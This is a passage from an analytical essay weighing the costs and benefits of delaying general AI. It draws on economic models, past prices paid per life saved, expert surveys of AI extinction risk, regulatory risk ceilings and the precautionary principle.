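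Most people who die in a given year are also old. If the people saved by better medicine had 10 years left on average, compared with 40 for the typical American, then counting life-years instead of lives reduces the 0.45 points to about 0.11, and the total to 0.35.

### The largest gamble worth taking

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks instead how much risk of extinction people should accept to have advanced AI at all. In his simplest model, set out in a working paper (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People can stop using it whenever they like, and if they have survived, their consumption stays for ever at the level it has reached.

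One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as the extra growth outweighs the expected loss of life:

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

Jones values a year of life for an American at about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption (10% / 1%). The multiple rises as people get richer, because there is less they still want to buy and they want more time to enjoy what they have. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion.

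| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to welfare however rich that person already is. The multiple therefore rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold for the multiple to reach ten, and by then people have taken a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the multiple reaches ten after another few years of growth.

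The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth five times their consumption. It is already worth six times, so they should never start, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

Rich and poor people should also disagree about how long to use AI despite its risks. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes twice the American average values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption and should refuse to use AI at all. Someone who consumes half the average should use it for about 11 years and accept an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe. A slowdown designed by rich people may therefore require poor people to give up more than they would choose to.

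In the model, the economy doesn't grow without AI, and a pause doesn't make AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension for non-economists, adds growth without AI and the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. Either change makes stopping or waiting more attractive.

Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the start or raises growth to 10 per cent a year. People with log utility again accept a risk of 33 per cent, while those with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 accept 2 per cent or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even people with a risk aversion of 3 accept a risk of about 25 per cent.

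Longer lives have this effect because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose 1 per cent of people die each year and we discount future years by 1 per cent a year. The value of the life ahead is then 1 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. If the death rate halves, it becomes 1 / (0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. Trading 50 years for a chance at 67 is worthwhile if the risk of immediate death is below 25 per cent. This calculation is much simpler than Jones's model but gives the same answer.

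Someone willing to accept a 25 per cent risk to get AI may still have good reason to favour a short delay. The alternative in Jones's gamble is never getting AI, whereas a year's delay means losing only one year of it. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent now and would be 9 per cent after a year of safety work. Someone with a limit of 25 per cent should prefer AI now to no AI ever. But by the calculation above, a year's wait is as bad as 0.69 percentage points of added risk, and it removes a full point, so waiting is better still.

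### When to have the operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, who can expect about 40 more years on average. He assumes that superintelligence would end ageing, so that people would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average.

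If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). That limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent.

Bostrom then assumes that people can wait while safety work lowers the risk from AI. They should keep waiting as long as another year reduces that risk by more than it adds to the risk of dying from other causes. The table applies this rule with an initial risk of 20 per cent and the life expectancies above. I invented the rates of progress, but the pattern matches Bostrom's.

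| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 20% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The longest waits are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because very slow work reduces the risk too little to be worth the deaths during the wait, and very fast work needs only a short one. Bostrom finds that most of these waits are still under ten years unless the initial risk is very high. Discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the waits, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

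These waits are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people will die in the next few years. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. This is about a third of the model's rate because most people are not yet old. With a rate of 0.8 per cent, the best wait in the middle row rises from about three years to about eight.

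Bostrom suggests that the best strategy may often be to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This fits Amodei's point about bacteria, since researchers can learn more from general AI itself than from a weaker system. The strategy requires companies to stop when continuing would be most profitable. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

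The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). Bostrom is more cautious than that suggests. He told readers of the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In 2003 he had shown that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

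### Learning before it is too late to turn back

A delay can also be useful without making AI safer, if people learn in the meantime how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools that come to rely on chatbots and can't give them up after finding that pupils learn less.

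Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes ten years on average to appear. Their estimate falls to 9.1 per cent after one year without a disaster, 3.9 per cent after ten and 1.5 per cent after twenty. The best policy is to let the safest industries adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows.

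Faster growth can make it best to adopt the technology more slowly, even though it raises the cost of a delay in the growth table above. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth also makes a disaster worse, because a more capable technology does more damage. When growth is fast enough, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it, while an irreversible disaster could ruin all of it. The growth table holds the price of a life fixed. If AI would make lives much richer or longer, dying before enjoying such a life is a greater loss, and the break-even should be lower than the table gives.

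The model supports gradual adoption more strongly than a year's delay for all of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that people learn about the technology's dangers at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If dangers appear only when people use AI widely, people would learn little during a year's delay. The model also deals with damage to output rather than extinction, after which nobody could use what they had learned.

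Companies adopt AI too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it does, which is a reason not to leave the pace to them. A social media company, for example, may profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. Taxes tailored to each industry could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can ban the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk looks low enough. Such a ban gives up less growth than delaying general AI everywhere.

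### Growing out of danger

Waiting could also leave people exposed for longer to other catastrophes. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, in work he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on safety, so the risk rises and then falls. Faster growth can raise the risk for a while but still improve the chance of long-run survival by bringing the safer period forward.

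To estimate this effect roughly, suppose that wars, engineered viruses and other dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year until incomes have doubled, and none after that. With growth of 3 per cent a year, incomes double in 23.4 years. If general AI arrives a year late and growth is 2 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent afterwards, they double in 23.8 years. The extra third of a year adds about 0.07 percentage points of risk, which raises the break-even for a year's delay from 0.69 to 0.76 percentage points.

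The effect would be larger if general AI were the main protection against those dangers, for example by helping to stop new viruses quickly. A year's delay would then mean a full extra year of exposure, or 0.2 points. But the argument doesn't work if the main danger comes from the arrival of general AI, because getting there sooner does not shorten that danger and leaves less time to prepare. The argument also depends on richer societies spending more on safety, and the United States, one of the richest in history, has spent very little on defence against asteroids.

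## Whether past trade-offs can set the acceptable cost of delay

This table puts the earlier cases into common units.

| Case | Cost | Fall in the risk of death | Implied cost per life | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK lockdown orders, spring 2020 | about $370 a head | 2.5 to 4.3 in 10,000 | $0.9–1.5 million | Modelled |
| Whole US response to Covid-19 | $3,400 a head | 30 in 10,000 (assumed) | $1.1 million | Paid, but lives saved assumed |
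| NRC price for averting a radiation dose | $7,300 per person-rem | 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem | $12.6 million | Official |
| German reactor closures | about $20 a head each year | None: the risk rises by at least 2 in a million a year | No price | Modelled |
| EU carbon permits | $80 a tonne | 1.1 to 2.3 deaths per 10,000 tonnes | $350,000–$750,000 | Paid, but deaths modelled |
| US asteroid defence | $9 a head over ten years | 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years | $750,000 | Paid, but risk guessed |

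(The German row uses the lowest estimate of deaths from smoke and leaves their value out of the cost. The carbon row counts deaths anywhere in the world, without discounting.)

Only the NRC's figure is a price an agency stated in advance. The other figures come from dividing a cost by an estimate of the lives saved, and that estimate is usually less reliable than the cost.

The idea of using such figures to judge a new technology goes back at least to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so its past record shows what it will tolerate. Applied to a delay of general AI, the argument needs four premises:

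1. Past choices give a usable price for safety.
2. The people who made those choices weighed the cost against the danger, so the price deserves respect.
3. The danger from AI resembles the earlier dangers, including in how well anyone can estimate it.
4. A delay is a similar sacrifice: about as easy to reverse, about as long, and borne by similar people.

If all four hold, a society should accept a delay that costs no more per expected life saved than it has paid before, and refuse one that costs more.

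### What the range of prices rules out

The highest price in the table is 36 times the lowest. The ratio would be nearly 800 if the table included the $67,000 that the UK accepted by locking down when it did rather than three days later, and the $53 million for the EPA's rule on uranium mill waste.

Even so, the range in the table settles some cases. If general AI adds one percentage point to growth, a year's delay costs about $23,500 per person in lost income. The delay is worth that cost at every price in the table if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 6.7 percentage points, and at none of them if it lowers it by less than 0.19. A six-week pause in one training run is worth its cost even at the lowest price if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1,800. Counting the people who would die waiting for better medicine raises all these thresholds. Most of the dispute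 over a delay of a year or two falls between the two limits, where whether the delay is worth it depends on which precedent one picks.

The failures are also less certain than the passes, because what a society has paid is only a minimum for what it would pay. Showing that a delay costs too much requires a comparable measure that a society rejected because of its price, and the table contains none. The closest examples are the rules the EPA rejected in the 1980s, which cost $142 million or more per life. A year's delay would cost less than that per life even if it lowered the risk by only 0.02 points. Precedents of this kind can therefore support a delay, but they can hardly ever rule one out.

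### Whether anyone judged the price acceptable

The best reason to respect these prices is that elected governments accepted them. Wage studies measure what workers accept for themselves, but delaying AI is a decision for everybody, so a parliamentary vote seems to be better evidence of what is acceptable. Some engineers have also held that society should decide which risks to accept. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first detailed estimate of accident risks at American reactors, left that judgement to "a broader segment of society".

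But a government can make a decision without weighing its costs and benefits. British ministers locked down when they had no choice left, some of the politicians who fought nuclear power had ties to coal, and Congress ordered a search for asteroids and then barely funded it. We can still divide the cost by the lives saved in each case, and the result looks the same as if the government had deliberately chosen to pay that much per life.

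Later reversals offer a rough test of whether past trade-offs are a reliable guide. In autumn 2010 the German government extended the lives of its reactors by an average of 12 years. A few months later, after Fukushima, it decided to close them. The accident held lessons about flooding and backup power, but German reactors were no more dangerous in spring 2011 than they had been the previous autumn. The official US value of a tonne of carbon dioxide has changed even more, and far more than climate science has. Within about ten years it ranged between $1 and $190 and then disappeared from most federal analyses.

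Some reversals are weaker evidence that a country changed what it would pay to save a life. Japan decided in 2023 to let reactors run for more than 60 years, and Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, both after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices. Closing reactors had become more expensive, so a country could change its policy without changing that amount.

A trade-off probably deserves more weight if it outlasts the mood in which a government accepted it. Europe's carbon market has operated since 2005, through recessions and many changes of government. Germany's nuclear phase-out partly passes this test. Most Germans still supported it four years after Fukushima, but few of them can have known how many people the extra coal smoke was killing.

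### How well anyone knew the odds

Governments had to guess how deadly Covid-19 was, but their guesses improved every week because doctors could count the sick and the dead. In early March 2020 the World Health Organization reported that 3.4 per cent of confirmed cases had died. Two weeks later, Imperial College assumed in its projections that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. The two death rates that Hall and colleagues used, 0.81 and 0.44 per cent of the population, differ by less than a factor of two. Astronomers can also improve their estimates through observation. Chevalier notes that the chance of the asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth peaked at 3 per cent in February 2025, and further tracking soon showed that it was not a threat.

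By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so engineers had no disasters from which to estimate the risk. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT therefore broke possible accidents down into chains of smaller failures, estimated how often each failure happens, and multiplied the estimates. For example, if a large pipe burst once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling failed once in every 100 times it was needed, a burst pipe with no cooling would happen once in 100,000 years. But the true rate may be much higher if an earthquake can break the pipe and the cooling system at once.

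The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, found the plan for the study persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet. The finished study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. It estimated the average American's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. The stated uncertainty in its probabilities was a factor of about five either way.

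Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's method sound but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, only that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The study's team had too little data, had made statistical mistakes and had not dealt properly with failures that share a cause, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC then said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable.

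Other reviewers thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, although it agreed that the error bars were much too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a short paper named after the study's report number, compared the core-melt estimate with operating experience and concluded that the estimate could not be too low.

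The study's estimate of the core-melt rate was probably too low. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima make three core-melt accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 6,700, which is three times the study's rate. Counting Fukushima's three melted reactors separately raises that to five times. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose design the study did not cover, gives two to four times, depending on how Fukushima is counted. That is a respectable error for a first attempt to estimate the rate of a disaster nobody had seen, but it also suggests that people who know a technology well can confidently underestimate its risks.

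AI researchers have no death counts or failure rates from which to calculate the risk, so the estimates come from surveys of their opinions. The research group AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published in leading outlets. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18 per cent.

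Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the estimates behind the median varied widely. A quarter of the AI researchers surveyed said 1 per cent or less, and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, the same ratio as in the range that Rasmussen's team claimed. But the team's range was supposed to contain the truth nine times in ten, whereas the range from 1 to 25 per cent covers only the middle half of the researchers' answers.

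The answers also depend on who responds and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend a debate at Harvard, and got a median answer of about 50 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

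Studies of AI risk define "catastrophe" very differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the median expert put the chance at only 1 per cent by 2030, even with rapid AI progress.

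*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that none of these experts has a record of predicting such events. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, says a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times, 2026).

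This ignorance can matter as much as the price of a life. If a year of safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, then at $10 million per life a year's delay is not worthwhile for someone who puts the initial risk at 1 per cent, but is well worth it for someone who puts it at 25 per cent. The researchers also disagree about pace, with 34 per cent saying they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster, 29 per cent if it continued at its current speed and 34 per cent if it slowed down.

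The most useful survey answer for judging a delay compares slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of the same catastrophe, which would kill at least a tenth of humanity, by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. That 8-point difference changes each person's risk of death by at least 0.8 points, which is more than a one-year delay needs to break even. But AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and surpasses the best people in the rapid one, a gap that could easily amount to ten years' delay. A difference of 0.8 points is too small to justify a delay that long, which would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would kill well over a tenth of humanity.

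### Reversibility, duration and who pays

A government can lift a lockdown in a day, and a company can restart a training run almost as easily, but it may be impossible to withdraw general AI once the world depends on it or has lost control of it. A delay keeps open the choice of whether to introduce it, which is a reason to accept greater losses than the pandemic figures suggest. Delay isn't wholly reversible, though, because people who die of a disease that AI would have cured don't benefit when the delay ends. A long delay could also be hard to end, because an international agreement would create agencies and habits that sustain it. The German closures show how an emergency measure can become permanent.

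The cases also differ in how long the losses last. Britain lost 6 per cent of a year's output in the first half of 2020, and most people expected the loss to end with the emergency. In the example above, a single year's delay leaves income about 1 per cent lower for decades. Accepting a loss they expected to be temporary is poor evidence that people would accept one that lasts decades. Climate policy is a closer match, since Europeans have paid for it for 20 years and the benefits come late. But much of what they pay for, such as cleaner air, is useful even if warming turns out to be mild.

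The burden also falls on different people. During the pandemic, the young gave up schooling and work mainly to protect the old. Delaying AI would be closer to the reverse, because the old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting for better medicine, while the young have the most years to lose in an extinction. People in poor countries would also give up growth they need more than anyone else. A voter who thought lockdowns were fair could reasonably object to a delay, and one who thought they were unfair could reasonably support it.

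Asteroid defence comes closest in what is at stake, because it protects everyone whether or not they pay. Some countries still contribute through the European Space Agency, which has spent about $398 million on Hera, a mission to inspect the asteroid that NASA struck. But Chevalier points out that the means of removing the danger are much better defined for asteroids than for AI. She expects that, with several years' warning, a space agency may eventually be able to deflect an asteroid almost every time, but nobody can say that any amount of safety work would remove the danger from AI as reliably.

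### The official value of a life on its own

A government could ignore the precedents and apply the same $14.1 million that HHS uses for other rules. The case for this is strong, because the figure comes mostly from people who accepted a risk themselves and were paid for it, and it is not affected by the mistakes of March 2020. Using it would also hold AI policy to the same standard as food safety or medicine, and critics could check the calculation.

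The official value of a statistical life works best for small measures. A six-week break from one training run would cost each person less than $200 and reduce risk by less than the reductions in wage studies, so the precedents seem to add little to that decision. A ten-year delay would cost about $235,000 per person, more than two and a half times GDP per person. At that scale, the amount people will pay for a given reduction in risk has to fall as they run out of money. The official value also leaves out future generations, which some people regard as the main reason to worry about extinction.

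### A ceiling on risk

Regulators sometimes choose an acceptable level of risk first, and the cost depends on that choice. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear plants, under which accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death or their risk of dying of cancer. That came to about 1 in 2 million a year for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The goals guide the NRC's rules but are not conditions of a plant's licence. Britain's safety regulator sets a looser limit. It normally treats a risk to the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, it expects companies to reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly out of proportion.

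A ceiling on risk is attractive because it protects people who never agreed to take the risk. Under a cost-benefit test, a large enough rise in other people's incomes can justify almost any danger to those who live next to a hazardous plant. A ceiling rules that out, and it doesn't require putting a monetary value on a life.

For general AI, the British limit and the NRC's goal imply very different delays. A 10 per cent risk spread over 75 years is about 1 in 750 a year, far above both. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Britain would tolerate that risk if companies kept reducing it, but it is about 100 times the NRC's goal. If safety work removed 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, reducing the 10 per cent risk to the British limit would take about 12 years, and reducing it to the NRC's goal would take about 35.

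A ceiling on risk leaves out what people lose by waiting. A limit on reactor accidents does not count deaths from coal smoke, and a limit on AI risk would not count the patients whom AI might have saved. Applying a ceiling also requires a probability that someone can verify. The 1975 study had failure data for pumps and valves, yet Lewis and colleagues complained that people had misused it to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. For AI, a regulator would be comparing a limit of 1 in 10,000 with survey estimates.

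### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for dangers that nobody can measure. Governments at the 1992 Rio summit adopted a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to this version, but stronger ones forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

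The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids every option, because every option carries risks. It forbids both running a reactor that might melt down and closing it, because the coal plant that replaces it will kill people. By the same reasoning, it forbids both building general AI, which might kill everyone, and delaying it, because some people will die who might have lived. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice one danger and overlook the others. People who focus on AI could overlook much of the risk of global catastrophe. Even in a world of slow AI progress, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute attributes about 70 per cent of that risk to other causes.

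The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule that avoids much of this. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could realistically end in an unacceptable disaster, and people care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein himself has come to support special precautions against catastrophes.

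General AI easily meets the first condition, and extinction is worse than anything a year's delay could do. There is more disagreement about whether the threat is realistic. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and that many accounts of how AI would kill everyone are too vague to disprove. In the same article, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University says that a design alone would not be enough to make a virus, because assembling one depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right. These objections count against particular stories more than against the danger as a whole, but a rule of acting on every such story would stop most new technologies.

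The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person on a good income might care little about having general AI a year sooner, but someone with an incurable cancer may care about that more than anything else. Gardiner's rule also sets no limit on the delay. If it justifies waiting a year because nobody knows the odds, it justifies waiting another year if the odds are still unknown then.
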